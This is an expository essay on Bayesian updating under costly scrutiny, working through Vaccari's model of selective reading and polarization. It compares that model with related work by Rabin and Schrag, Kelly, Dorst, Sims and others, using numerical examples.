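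They also find that a doctor's threshold is hard to determine. Doctors asked directly say they would not treat below a 20 to 50 per cent probability of disease, while calculations from the harms of the disease and the treatment give 2 to 3 per cent. One explanation they offer is that doctors mind harm they cause more than harm they allow. Predictions of who will test, or who will read on, therefore depend on which threshold is used.

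In a study of patients with HIV in Uganda, 50 of the 90 who began treatment for tuberculosis after a negative sputum smear had no Xpert test, although the clinic had one. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* (Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2017) argues that skipping the test can be sensible. It estimates the probability of disease in the group at 17 per cent and uses a treatment threshold of 12 per cent, taken from Rwanda. A negative Xpert result is weak evidence against the disease, so it could not bring a patient below that threshold if their probability of disease was above about 28 per cent before the test. By these estimates, an average patient was worth testing, but one with several other signs of the disease was not. Signs of tuberculosis outside the lungs were more common among the untested (50 per cent against 17), but abnormal chest X-rays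 were less common (54 per cent against 69), so these figures don't show whether the doctors skipped the test for the patients they were surest had the disease.

In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan objects that the threshold approach treats every test as giving a plain yes or no. Many tests give a graded result, and ignoring that makes testing look worthwhile for too few patients. The objection also applies to the surveyor's report, because its body can do more than point to A or B. It may describe a little damp or a roof about to fall in. Suppose that one defective house in twenty has a fault so plain that no sound house could show it. A buyer with a prior of 0.9 that the house is sound, who has seen an unfavourable summary, thinks there is one chance in seven of a defect. She should therefore pay up to about 0.007 for the chance of finding such a fault, which is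 very little but more than the zero she would pay in Vaccari's model.

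## When the same signal drives two people apart

High initially assigns A a probability of 0.70, and Low assigns it 0.30. Suppose scrutiny costs 0.1, and the first part of the signal points to A while the second points to B. The first part moves High to 0.78 and Low to 0.39, narrowing the gap between them from 0.40 to 0.39. High stops there, but Low reads the second part and drops to 0.14, so they end 0.64 apart despite having access to the same signal.

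If High had read on as well, she would have ended at 0.47. Both would then have moved towards B, and the gap would have narrowed to 0.33.

### Diverging and opposite updating

Two people's beliefs *diverge* when they end further apart than they began. The two show *opposite updating*, which Vaccari calls inverse updating, when one person's probability for A rises and the other's falls. Either can happen without the other, so Vaccari defines polarization as both happening together.

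Two people's beliefs can diverge even when they see the same signal. Suppose their prior probabilities for A are 0.90 and 0.99, and the signal points to B with an accuracy of 0.8. It divides each person's odds on A by four, which lowers the probabilities to 0.69 and 0.96. Both people have moved towards B, but the gap between them has grown from 0.09 to 0.27, because the same proportional change in the odds moves a probability further when it is nearer one half. Vaccari writes in one passage that people who process the same information must converge, but later correctly allows that they may diverge as long as they move in the same direction.

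People who update in opposite directions can also end up closer together. Suppose two people with priors of 0.10 and 0.50 receive the same signal as High and Low. The person at 0.10 stops after the first part and moves up to 0.14, while the person at 0.50 reads on and moves down to 0.27. The gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.13.

### What polarization requires

The two people move apart only if exactly one of them reads on. If both stop or both read on, they multiply their odds by the same number and so move in the same direction. After a first part that points to A, the cost must lie between 0.02 and 0.19, the most that High and Low, respectively, would pay to read on. A more accurate second part can also end the polarization. If its accuracy were 0.95, High would pay up to 0.17 to see it, so at a cost of 0.1 she would read on and move towards B, as Low does.

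For some pairs of people, no cost would lead one to examine the rest of the signal and the other not to. After a first part that points to A, somebody with a prior of 0.16 has an interim belief of 0.22, and High has one of 0.78. Each is equally sure of her guess, so each would pay up to the same 0.02. Vaccari calls two such people *reciprocal* and defines them by a long equation that reduces to their interim beliefs adding up to one. These two are reciprocal only when the first part points to A. If it had pointed to B, High would have paid up to 0.19 and the other person nothing.

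The two parts must also point to different states. If both point to A, the person who stops after one part moves towards A, and so does the person who reads everything.

The second part can reverse the effect of the first only if it is more accurate. If the first part favors A with accuracy 0.6 and the second favors B with accuracy 0.8, reading both multiplies the reader's odds on A by 3/2 × 1/4 = 3/8, so she ends below her prior. With the accuracies swapped, the factor is 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, so she ends above it, as does the person who stopped after the first part.

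Finally, whether the two people's beliefs move apart depends on which of them reads on. If the first part favours A, the one who stops becomes more confident in A and the one who reads on becomes less confident, so the gap is certain to widen if the one who reads on started out less confident in A. If the first part favours B, the gap is certain to widen if the one who reads on started out more confident in A. When these starting positions are reversed, the two people's beliefs move towards each other.

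This last condition is not quite necessary, though Vaccari presents it as strictly so. Two people who move towards each other can pass and end further apart than they started. Suppose their priors are 0.20 and 0.23, on either side of 0.22, the limit at which people begin to read on after a first part that favours A. The signal is again A followed by B. The person at 0.20 stops after the first part and rises to 0.27, while the person at 0.23 reads on and falls to 0.10. The gap between them grows from 0.03 to 0.17 and they move in opposite directions, so they polarize by Vaccari's definition. The proof excludes such cases because they require the first part's accuracy to exceed a certain fraction, which Vaccari takes to be always greater than one. The fraction is in fact always less than one, and for this pair it is 0.11.

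Whether this counts as polarization is partly a matter of definition. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) use the term divergence only when the person with the stronger belief in a hypothesis strengthens it and the person with the weaker belief weakens it. People who pass each other do the reverse, so under this definition Vaccari's condition is necessary after all. But the definition would hide what the pair at 0.20 and 0.23 shows, that two people who almost agree can end up well apart because one of them found the rest of the report barely worth reading.

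People who start with the same belief can also polarize if they have different amounts at stake, as Vaccari mentions in a footnote. For example, two people might both have High's prior of 0.70, but one stands to gain 1 from a right guess and the other 10. If the first part of the signal points to A, only the person with more to gain pays the 0.1 to examine the second part. If that part points to B, her belief in A falls to 0.47, while the other person's stays at 0.78.

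### How often it happens

At a cost of 0.1, the people who read on only after contrary news have priors between 0.22 and 0.39 or between 0.61 and 0.78. Any pair with one person from each band, such as High and Low, polarizes whenever the two parts disagree, whichever part comes first.

The probability that the parts disagree is the probability that the first is right and the second wrong, plus the probability of the reverse:

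θ1(1 − θ2) + θ2(1 − θ1) = θ1 + θ2 − 2θ1θ2.

With accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, this probability is 0.44. It is the same in both states, so High, Low and any observer would agree on it, whatever their priors.

Vaccari gets a different figure by multiplying the separate probabilities of the two parts as if they were unconditionally independent, which overstates how often disagreement occurs. With a prior of 0.7 the multiplication gives 0.49, and with a prior of one half it gives exactly 0.50 for any accuracies. The result also depends on the prior of whoever calculates it, so Vaccari concludes that observers with different priors would disagree about how likely polarization is, but High and Low would agree.

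The paper's main conclusion about frequency survives the correction. Vaccari shows that polarization happens at most half the time. The correct formula can be rewritten as

1/2 − 2(θ1 − 1/2)(θ2 − 1/2),

which is below one half whenever both accuracies are above it. The bound also covers people who pass each other, since they too need the parts to disagree.

Polarization is rarer for other pairs. Low and somebody with a prior of 0.9 both stop if the first part points to B. They polarize if the first part points to A and the second to B, because only Low reads the second part. The probability of this is 0.32 if the state is B and 0.12 if it is A, so here observers with different priors disagree about how likely polarization is. Low puts the chance at 0.26, and the person with the 0.9 prior puts it at 0.14.

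Some pairs never polarize at this cost. Two people with priors of 0.45 and 0.55 always read on, and two people with priors of 0.1 and 0.9 always stop. The second pair disagree far more than High and Low, but the signal cannot move their beliefs in opposite directions. However, Vaccari proves that if the second part is the more accurate and costs less than ΔU(θ2 − 1/2), which is 0.3 here, anyone who is not completely certain of the state could polarize with someone.

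### The average gap

On the whole, the signal makes High and Low disagree less, even though they have a 44 per cent chance of ending 0.64 apart. This is because the gap between them almost closes when the two parts agree. The table gives their final beliefs when scrutiny costs 0.1, and the beliefs they would hold if both read everything.

| First part, second part | High and Low at a cost of 0.1 | Gap | High and Low if both read everything | Gap |
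|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.78 and 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.93 and 0.72 | 0.21 |
| A, B | 0.78 and 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.47 and 0.14 | 0.33 |
| B, A | 0.86 and 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.86 and 0.53 | 0.33 |
| B, B | 0.28 and 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.07 | 0.21 |

The parts agree 56 per cent of the time, so at a cost of 0.1 the average gap between the two people's beliefs is 0.56 × 0.06 + 0.44 × 0.64, or 0.31, down from 0.40 at the start. If both read everything, it is 0.26. If both read only the first part, it is 0.39 whichever way that part points.

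These averages fall as people read more, and a theorem in Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), *Information Validates the Prior*, explains why. With two states, each of two people expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer, on average, to her own prior. This is because an agent's posteriors average out to her prior only when the average is taken under her own beliefs. High thinks that A is more likely than Low does, so she also thinks that Low is more likely to find evidence for A than Low expects. High expects Low's belief to rise on average from 0.30 to 0.31 if Low sees only the first part, to 0.39 if Low reads on after contrary news, and to 0.44 if Low reads everything.

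High expects her own belief to stay at 0.70 on average, however much she reads. Her belief ends above Low's in every row of the table, so the average gap she expects is 0.70 minus the average she expects for Low's belief, which again gives 0.39, 0.31 and 0.26. Low calculates the same three gaps but expects High's average belief to be the one that moves. If the evidence reveals the state for certain, both expect to end in complete agreement, but High expects their shared belief to average 0.70 and Low expects it to average 0.30.

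Polarization is therefore a poor measure of how much two people disagree. When scrutiny costs more than 0.19, High and Low never polarize, yet their average gap is at its widest. When it costs between 0.02 and 0.19, they polarize 44 per cent of the time, but the average gap is smaller. If the cost fell from 0.25 to 0.1, some pairs like High and Low would start to polarize, but the average gap across all such pairs would shrink.

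The theorem's corollary about average gaps assumes that both people see the same evidence. If only one of them reads on, the gap can grow on average, as it does for the two people with priors of 0.20 and 0.23. They start 0.03 apart and end 0.12 apart on average, because the one who reads on moves a long way up or down while the other hardly moves. If both or neither had read on, their average gap could not have grown. Selective reading can therefore widen the gap between people who start close together, even though it narrows the gap between people who start far apart, as High and Low do.

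### Polarization when everyone reads everything

High and Low can polarize only because one of them skips part of the signal. With two states and agreed accuracies, both would move in the same direction if they read the full signal. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) cites a theorem by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff that extends this result to any finite number of states in a single order. Under the theorem, if one Bayesian's beliefs start higher in the order than another's, no public signal can shift the higher beliefs as a whole up and the lower beliefs as a whole down.

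Bayesians can polarize even when reading the evidence takes no effort, if they are unsure about something besides the question itself. Jern and colleagues give the example of an unfinished chess game. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is stronger.

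Their more surprising example concerns a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Jern and colleagues construct a case in which this would be rational. Suppose that when most experts believe the right answer, 90 per cent of studies reach it. When most experts are wrong, their bias spoils the research, and a study is as likely to go one way as the other. Alice is 80 per cent sure that the death penalty deters crime and 80 per cent sure that most experts think it does not. Bob is 80 per cent sure that it does not deter crime and 80 per cent sure that most experts think it does.

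Two conflicting studies are then evidence that the experts are wrong. If the experts were right, the probability of a first study against deterrence and a second in favour of it would be 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If they were wrong, it would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Alice thinks that the experts are against her, so evidence that they are wrong is evidence that she is right. Her probability for deterrence rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Bob reasons the same way from the opposite starting point, and his probability falls from 0.20 to 0.12. They move apart even though both have read both studies and they agree about how studies come to be right or wrong.

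Jern and colleagues also work out when such divergence cannot happen. If the other things that people are unsure about affect the evidence only through the hypothesis itself, everybody must agree on which way the evidence points and so move in the same direction. Vaccari's signal is of this kind. If those other things can affect the evidence in some other way, as the experts' opinions do, people can move in opposite directions. To see whether such cases depend on carefully chosen numbers, Jern and colleagues drew the probabilities at random, 20,000 times in each of six simulations, and found divergence in 4.8 to 11.7 per cent of the draws. These are shares of imaginary situations, so we can't infer much from them about how common such disagreements are in life. Jern and colleagues do not claim that the people in the 1979 experiment reasoned like Alice and Bob, only that the results alone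 could not show that anyone had reasoned badly.

In the chess game and the death penalty example, the people disagree about one question, and a side issue determines how they read the evidence. Danenberg shows that Bayesians can polarize on every question at once. Suppose there are two questions, the best economic policy and the best immigration policy, and each has a liberal and a conservative answer. A liberal gives a probability of 3/8 to the liberal answer being right on both, 1/8 to the conservative answer being right on both, and 1/4 to each of the two mixtures, so she is 5/8 sure of the liberal answer on each question. A conservative has the same beliefs with liberal and conservative swapped. They then learn only that the right policies are either both liberal or both conservative.

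Both discard the mixtures. The liberal is left with a probability of 3/8 on the two liberal answers and 1/8 on the two conservative ones, so she becomes 3/4 sure of the liberal answer on each question. The conservative becomes 3/4 sure of the conservative one. Further evidence of the same kind would never bring them back together, because it could not distinguish the two possibilities that remain. With two questions and two answers to each, Danenberg proves that this is essentially the only kind of public signal that can permanently drive people apart on both questions. A signal that paired a liberal answer on one question with a conservative answer on the other could not. This might help explain why Americans' views on different issues have become more extreme and more consistent with one another, although Danenberg does not model the source of the evidence that the issues go together.

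Even here, the liberal and the conservative both become more confident that the liberal answer is right on both questions. The liberal's probability doubles from 3/8 to 3/4, and the conservative's doubles from 1/8 to 1/4. A poll that asked about each issue separately would show only the widening gap between them. Danenberg proves that no public signal can polarize Bayesians in a stronger sense, which would require them to diverge about all such combinations as well.

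Sometimes people have learned about the side issue in private. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, imagine a large country deciding whether to back a rebellion against a foreign dictator. Some citizens have come to see the dictator as hostile and others as fairly moderate. The same news about the rebels may then convince the first group that the rebels would be an improvement and the second group that they would not.

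In the formal model, there are two facts, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and people bet on whether they match. Each person first gets a private clue about one of the facts, and then everybody sees public clues about the other. Suppose that every clue is right 70 per cent of the time. One person's private clue says that the first fact is 1, and another person's says that it is 0. Both still think there is an even chance of a match, because neither knows anything about the second fact. A public clue that the second fact is 1 raises the first person's estimate to 0.58 and lowers the other's to 0.42. As more public clues settle the second fact, the estimates approach 0.70 and 0.30. The two people always agree about the second fact, but the clues about it drive them apart on the bet. On average, odd-numbered public clues widen the gap and even-numbered ones leave it unchanged. The gap closes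 only if public clues about the first fact arrive as well. Andreoni and Mylovanov note that a model of Kondor's from the same period works similarly, with private information determining how people interpret public signals.

These disagreements differ from the one between High and Low in what would end them. If High read the second part, she would move to 0.47, and she and Low would both have moved towards B. If Low mentioned having ended at 0.14, High, knowing Low's prior, could infer that the second part pointed to B and reach 0.47 without reading it. Reading more of the two studies on the death penalty would not help Alice and Bob, because they have already taken in everything in them. They disagree because their opinions of the experts differ. If both learned that most experts believe in deterrence, the conflict between the studies would count as evidence against deterrence for both of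 them, taking Alice from 0.80 to 0.59 and Bob from 0.20 to 0.08.

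## Why partial reading looks like bias

Suppose High has read a summary that favours the house but not the body of the report, which describes a defect. She is now 78 per cent sure that the house is sound. Someone who has read the whole report and assumes that she has too will conclude that she reasons badly. Vaccari analyses single agents from the point of view of this *full-information observer*, who sees both parts of the signal and judges the agent as if she had seen them too.

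### Three apparent mistakes

If High had read both parts, her probability for A would have been 0.47. Because she read only the first, a signal that on balance favours B has made her surer of A, which she already believed. The observer will call this confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in a way that suits one's existing opinion. The pattern appears when the first part agrees with the agent's leaning, the second part contradicts it and is more accurate, and reading the second part costs more than she expects to gain from it. For High, that is any cost above 0.02.

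When the cost is above 0.19, High also stops after a first part that points to B. If the unread second part points to A, her belief ends at 0.61, although reading both parts would have brought it to 0.86. Vaccari calls this a disproving pattern. It cannot occur at costs between 0.02 and 0.19, because High then reads on after contrary news. At those costs, an observer would see her belief move in the wrong direction only when the move favored her existing opinion.

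Underreaction occurs whenever the two parts agree and the agent stops after the first. If both point to A, High's belief in A stays at 0.78, while the observer, starting from the same prior, reaches 0.93.

Overreaction requires the first part to be the more accurate one and the second to contradict it. Suppose an agent has a prior of 0.5, the first part has an accuracy of 0.8 and points to A, and the second has an accuracy of 0.6 and points to B. She stops after the first part with a belief in A of 0.80, whereas both parts together would give 0.73. Such an agent never examines the second part, however low the cost, so she overreacts whenever it contradicts the first.

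| Pattern | What the parts point to | More accurate part | Belief on stopping | Belief from both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory | First for the agent's leaning, second against | Second | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Disproving | First against the agent's leaning, second for | Second | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Underreaction | The same state | Either | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Overreaction | Different states | First | 0.80 | 0.73 |

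A belief of 0.78 is still correct for somebody who has read only the summary. After a first part for A, High expects the second to agree with it two times in three. Reading both parts would put her belief at 0.93 if they agreed and 0.47 if they didn't, and 2/3 × 0.93 + 1/3 × 0.47 is 0.78. Compared with a full reading, she looks underconfident when the parts agree and overconfident when they disagree, but the differences cancel once weighted by how often each case occurs. If her prior is accurate, 78 per cent of the houses to which she assigns this belief are sound.

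The observer's impression also depends on which cases they see. At a cost of 0.1, High gives herself a 36 per cent chance of underreacting and an 18 per cent chance of showing the confirmatory pattern. If the house is defective, these probabilities are 8 and 32 per cent. Somebody who studied only buyers of bad houses would therefore find a lot of apparent confirmation bias.

### When the error is real

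The agent may instead have seen the contrary evidence and misread it. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, model a person who starts out thinking two hypotheses equally likely and receives a series of equally accurate signals. Once she leans towards one hypothesis, she reads every signal that supports it correctly, but with a fixed probability she mistakes a contrary signal for a supporting one. She is unaware of this and applies Bayes' rule to the signals she thinks she saw.

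Their example is a teacher who wants to know whether Marta or Bart is the smarter pupil. Suppose that each signal has an accuracy of 0.6 and that the teacher misreads half of the signals that contradict his current view. He thinks he has seen three signals for Marta and then two for Bart, so he gives Marta a probability of 0.60. An observer who knows about his bias will give less weight to the second and third signals, because he already favoured Marta when they arrived. Each would have looked like support for Marta 80 per cent of the time if she were smarter and 70 per cent of the time if she were not, so its likelihood ratio is 8/7 instead of 3/2. The two signals for Bart count in full, since the teacher never misreads in that direction. The observer therefore gives Marta a probability of 0.47, which makes Bart slightly more likely to be the smarter pupil.

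The bias can also make people too cautious. If the teacher thinks he saw two signals for Bart and then three for Marta, he again gives Marta 0.60. The correct figure is 0.66, because he may have misread the second signal while he favoured Bart. Rabin and Schrag show that overconfidence is still the usual result, since people have typically held their current opinion for most of the time they were collecting evidence.

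More evidence may not help the teacher. If signals have an accuracy of 0.6 and he misreads more than one in six of those that contradict him, then once he favours the wrong pupil he will on average see more support for his opinion than opposition to it. He may end up nearly certain of something false. This could not happen to High, because if independent reports on the same house kept arriving, the free summaries would eventually lead her to the truth even if she never read the body of a report.

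Rabin and Schrag distinguish the bias they model from rational stopping. If processing information takes effort, a person would naturally continue until her beliefs were strong enough and then stop, which they treat as compatible with Bayesian reasoning. They also describe a subtler error, in which a teacher sensibly reads an ambiguous exam answer in light of what he knows about the pupil, but then counts his own opinion twice by treating the resulting grade as fresh evidence.

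Limited memory can produce similar patterns. *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson 2003) models a person who receives free signals until, at some unpredictable moment, she has to make a choice. She cannot store them all. Her memory has only a few states, arranged in a line, and each signal can move her up or down the line. Wilson proves that if there are at least three states and the signals are likely to go on for a long time, the best rule has her almost never leave either end state. Once she reaches one, she ignores nearly everything she hears.

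Wilson uses this to explain polarization. Two people each have a dial with four settings, where 1 means confidence in B and 4 means confidence in A. One starts at 2 and the other at 3. Both see a signal for B followed by two for A. The person at 2 drops to 1 and probably ignores the rest. The person at 3 drops to 2 and then climbs to 4. Both are now surer of what they already leaned towards. The limit on memory also limits what a person can learn. With three settings and signals that are correct 60 per cent of the time, she chooses correctly about 69 per cent of the time, however long the evidence continues.

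Wilson's person took in the evidence and then lost it, while High never saw it, but both hold beliefs that are right on average given the information they have. In Wilson's model, the belief attached to each setting is correct across all the histories that could have led to it. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found that almost two thirds of participants in an experiment on financial advice made choices that fitted a limited-memory model.

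Compte and Postlewaite (2012), in *Belief Formation*, start from a similar limit but assume that people use one way of processing evidence for many different problems. They show that ignoring weak signals is then optimal. Their example is Robert, who believes in extrasensory perception because his mother telephoned just after he had thought of her. Each call that came when he was not thinking of her was weak evidence against his theory. He ignored all of these calls, though together they would have outweighed the coincidence. People who ignore weak signals are therefore prone to accept theories with a little strong evidence for them and a lot of weak evidence against them.

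In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) model a person who first simplifies a problem by concentrating on the states that a signal most readily brings to mind, and then processes the signal imprecisely. Imprecision makes her respond too little, while concentrating on a few states usually makes her respond too much. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be good, with a 70 per cent chance of rising in price, or bad, with a 30 per cent chance. After a rise, her probability that the asset is good should go from 0.50 to 0.70, but she raises it by less. If there are instead five equally likely kinds of asset, with chances of 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30 per cent, a rise should increase her probability of the best kind only from 0.20 to 0.28, but she thinks mainly of that kind and raises it too far.

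In their experiments, participants saw a ball drawn from one of several bags and then estimated the probability that it had come from each bag. With two equally likely bags, participants generally underreacted. With three, most overreacted, and the overreaction grew as the number of bags rose to eleven. Vaccari supports the underreaction in the model by quoting a 2019 review by Benjamin, which found that people in experiments usually infer too little from evidence. These experiments weaken that support, because a ball in plain view has no unread part. Reading costs could explain underreaction to the ball only if they included the effort of working out what it implies, and even then they would not explain why adding a third bag reverses the error.

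### Telling the explanations apart

If the cost of reading causes the confirmatory pattern, lowering that cost or raising the stakes should remove it. High would stop showing the pattern if the cost fell below 0.02 or if, at a cost of 0.1, a right guess were worth more than 4.5 to her instead of 1.

Raising the stakes is an imperfect test because it works only on people whose guess the second part could change. The agent who overreacted would not read the second part, however high the stakes. Making everyone read both parts would be a cleaner test. If reading costs are the only cause, all the patterns in the table should then disappear. But Rabin and Schrag's teacher would still misread evidence, and the person in Wilson's model would still forget it.

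Written notes would fix the problem for Wilson's person but not for the teacher, whose notes would record what he thought he saw. Raising the stakes would not help Wilson's person if her memory stayed the same size, because multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change which rule is best. For the teacher, a stronger incentive to gather evidence can do harm. Rabin and Schrag sketch a case in which an employer prefers not to reward a biased employee for researching investments, even when the research is easy, because the employee would become overconfident and take too many risks. They also mention an early experiment in which paying people for good judgments did not reduce their overconfidence. Since overconfidence can have other causes, this result is only weak evidence about readers like High.

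### Is a selective reader's belief justified?

The observer may accept that reading takes effort and still object that High looks closely only at news she doesn't like. Philosophers have debated whether someone who does this is entitled to the beliefs she ends up with.

Thomas Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) begins with a worse habit than partial reading, which he calls Kripkean dogmatism after a puzzle posed by Saul Kripke. Someone who believes that the death penalty deters murder might reason that any evidence against this must be misleading, and that she can therefore ignore it. A dogmatist who consulted two equally reliable authorities with opposite views would believe whichever one she asked first. The reasoning fails because, as Gilbert Harman pointed out, once the contrary evidence arrives she may no longer be justified in the belief that was her reason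 for ignoring it.

People in polarization experiments spend more time on contrary evidence than on agreeable evidence, and the faults they find in it are often real. Kelly imagines Cebes, a character in Plato, doubting that the soul is immortal as he listens to Socrates argue that it is. If Cebes rejects the argument only because he thinks its conclusion is false, he is a dogmatist. But if his doubt leads him to look harder and he finds that a key word changes its meaning halfway through, his reason for rejecting the argument is that flaw, which is as good a reason as it would be if a believer had found it.

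When a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour, someone who doubts that the death penalty deters murder is more likely to look for another explanation. If she finds a plausible one, the figures really do support deterrence less strongly for her than for someone who has not thought of it. Two people can therefore be justified in drawing different conclusions from the same data.

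Kelly argues that how long to examine a piece of evidence is a practical matter, which can depend on whether one has a flight to catch, but how confident to be afterwards should depend only on the evidence one has. High's decision to stop reading is practical in this sense, and her evidence supports a confidence of 0.78. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) reads Kelly as committed to the view that selective scrutiny is itself rational, and traces that view to his contrast with dogmatism. The contrast alone would be a weak defence, since a practice can be better than dogmatism and still be bad. Kelly's own claim is more cautious. He argues that scientists are right to work harder on anomalies than on results their theory already explains, and says only that it is then hard to condemn individuals for doing the same.

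However, Kelly thinks people who learn that they examine contrary evidence more closely should become less confident in their old opinions. Similarly, suppose everything you know about a man called Leopold comes from a friend who tells you everything bad about him and nothing good. Your low opinion of Leopold is reasonable until you find out what your friend is doing, and then you should revise it.

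To illustrate the correction, suppose that one study in three is sound, with an accuracy of 0.8, and the others are worthless, with an accuracy of 0.5. An unchecked study then has an accuracy of 0.6. High, whose prior for A is 0.7, sees one study for A and one for B, and checks only the one for B. If it proves worthless, she should discard it and raise her belief in A to 0.78, because the unchecked study for A still has a likelihood ratio of 3/2. If it proves sound, she should lower her belief to 0.47. She should expect it to prove worthless with probability 3/4, so her expected belief after checking is still 0.70, and checking only one side does not shift her belief on average.

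A careless High would treat the agreeable study as sound because she had found nothing wrong with it. She would end at 0.90 if the contrary study was worthless and at 0.70 if it was sound, so her confidence could never fall. Her mistake would be the weight she gave to the study she had not checked, not her choice to check the other one.

In Vaccari's model, High doesn't need to correct for having stopped. She decides whether to stop from her prior, the first part and the cost, so her stopping reveals nothing about the second part. She would need a correction if a friend had read the second part for her and promised to speak up only if it favoured the house. The friend's silence would then mean that the second part pointed to a defect, and High should lower her belief from 0.78 to 0.47. She would also need one if she had leafed through the second part and put it down when she noticed the word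 "damp".

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, accepts much of Kelly's argument but thinks it leaves out the most common case. Many people know they examine contrary evidence more closely and become polarized anyway, and they can often predict which way they will move. Dorst's example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose between Oxford and Harvard for graduate study in 1961. Most students at Oxford accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that most students at Harvard rejected. Cohen could therefore have predicted his future opinion from his choice of university, though that choice was not evidence for or against the distinction.

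High and Low may polarize, but as standard Bayesians neither can rationally predict which way her own belief will move, because her posteriors must average out to her prior, a requirement that Dorst calls Reflection. If Dorst is right that people often can predict this, reading costs alone do not explain how they become polarized.

Dorst's explanation is that some evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a rational person can be unsure how confident it should make her. In the main example, Haley can't see how a coin landed, but she sees a string of letters with gaps, which can be completed to make a word only if the coin landed heads. If she finds a word, she knows that it was heads. If she doesn't, she may have missed one, and Dorst argues that her confidence in heads should then fall only a little. Her confidence therefore rises on average. Looking for flaws in a study works the same way, because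 finding one is clear evidence and failing to find one is ambiguous. Each search can be expected to make a person more accurate, yet a long series of searches on the same side will predictably shift her opinion. Dorst concedes that somebody choosing a policy for her whole life would expect to do better by examining both sides equally.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard Bayesian reply, which is that Haley should find the most detailed question about her evidence that she can always answer with certainty, and update on the answer. Suppose the question is whether she found a word, and that she finds half of the words that exist. She succeeds a quarter of the time and becomes certain of heads. The rest of the time her probability for heads should fall to 1/3. Her average probability is then 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, so there is no drift. Dorst's result requires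 that Haley has relevant evidence beyond her success or failure, and that she cannot be certain what it supports. That seems plausible for somebody new to the task, but less so for somebody who has failed many times and later learned how often there was a word, because she would know how much a failure should lower her probability for heads.

Dorst's explanation and Vaccari's also make opposite predictions about effort. Dorst expects people who think harder to become more biased, because they search more for flaws on one side, and cites five earlier studies that found this. In Vaccari's model, an agent who makes the effort to read everything shows no apparent bias. Higher stakes should therefore reduce apparent bias if it comes from unread evidence, and increase it if it comes from a one-sided search for flaws. Telling people to examine both sides equally should reduce it in either case.

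## The same choice under Sims's rational inattention

High can read the whole body of the surveyor's report or none of it. A real buyer could also turn to the chapter on the roof, skim for the word "urgent", or ring the surveyor and ask whether he would buy the house himself. Each of these is a different signal, and some take much less time than others. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) lets the agent design any signal about the state, provided that it carries no more information than she can process. He measures the information with a quantity from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication.

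Sims, a macroeconomist, wanted to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to economic news. Researchers have since applied his idea to finance, hiring and politics (reviewed in Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021, *Rational Inattention*). It also applies to the buyer's simple guess between two states, where it leads her to collect a different kind of evidence from any in the surveyor's report.

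### Paying by the bit

The *entropy* of a belief measures how much the person who holds it does not know. For someone who gives state A the probability b, it is

H(b) = −b log b − (1 − b) log(1 − b).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 0.88 at 0.7, 0.72 at 0.8, 0.47 at 0.9, and zero when the person is certain.

The *mutual information* between a signal and the state is how much the signal lowers entropy on average. After a favourable summary, High's belief is 0.78 and its entropy is 0.76 bits. If she reads the body, her belief rises to 0.93 with probability 2/3, which has an entropy of 0.35, and falls to 0.47 with probability 1/3, which has an entropy of almost 1. Her average entropy afterwards is 0.57, so the body gives her 0.20 bits. An unfavourable body leaves her less certain than before, but average entropy can never rise,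 because H is concave. The amount of information also depends on the reader's starting belief, and a buyer who starts with no opinion gets 0.28 bits from the same forty pages.

A person needs three yes-or-no questions to find out which of eight equally likely states is true, so the entropy of her belief is 3 bits. Maćkowiak and colleagues explain that mutual information is proportional to the average number of symbols a person must receive when the message uses the most efficient code. If every symbol takes the same time, the cost of learning is also proportional to mutual information. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*, lists the properties that single out the entropy formula. The measure must depend only on the probabilities, be greatest when all states are equally likely, ignore states that cannot occur, and be additive, so that learning something in two stages gives the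 same total as learning it at once.

A *Shannon cost* is mutual information multiplied by a unit cost, λ. In Sims's 2003 paper, the agent instead had a fixed capacity, a maximum amount of information she could process, and she used it on whatever helped her most. Later work, including an influential paper by Matějka and McKay, more often lets the agent acquire as much information as she wants at λ per unit. This unit cost is easier to compare with Vaccari's processing cost than a fixed capacity is.

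### Solving the guess

The agent starts from a belief q, and the payoffs are the buyer's, so if she ends at the belief b she expects V(b), the larger of b and 1 − b. Her cost is λ times the difference between H(q) and the average of H(b), so what she expects overall is

average of [V(b) + λH(b)] − λH(q).

She cannot change the last term, so she wants final beliefs that make V(b) + λH(b) as high as possible on average. The only restriction is that they must average to q.

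V is lowest at one half, where the dome of H is highest, and their sum has two equal humps with a dip between them. On the right-hand side, where V(b) is just b, the slope of the sum (with natural logarithms) is

1 − λ ln[b/(1 − b)],

which is zero when the odds b/(1 − b) equal e^(1/λ). The humps are therefore at

b = e^(1/λ)/(1 + e^(1/λ)) and b = 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)).

An agent whose prior belief lies between the humps does best with a signal that always moves her belief to one hump or the other. If her prior lies outside them, the curve bends downwards there, and any signal would spread her beliefs to points whose average height is lower than the curve at her prior. She therefore learns nothing and guesses.

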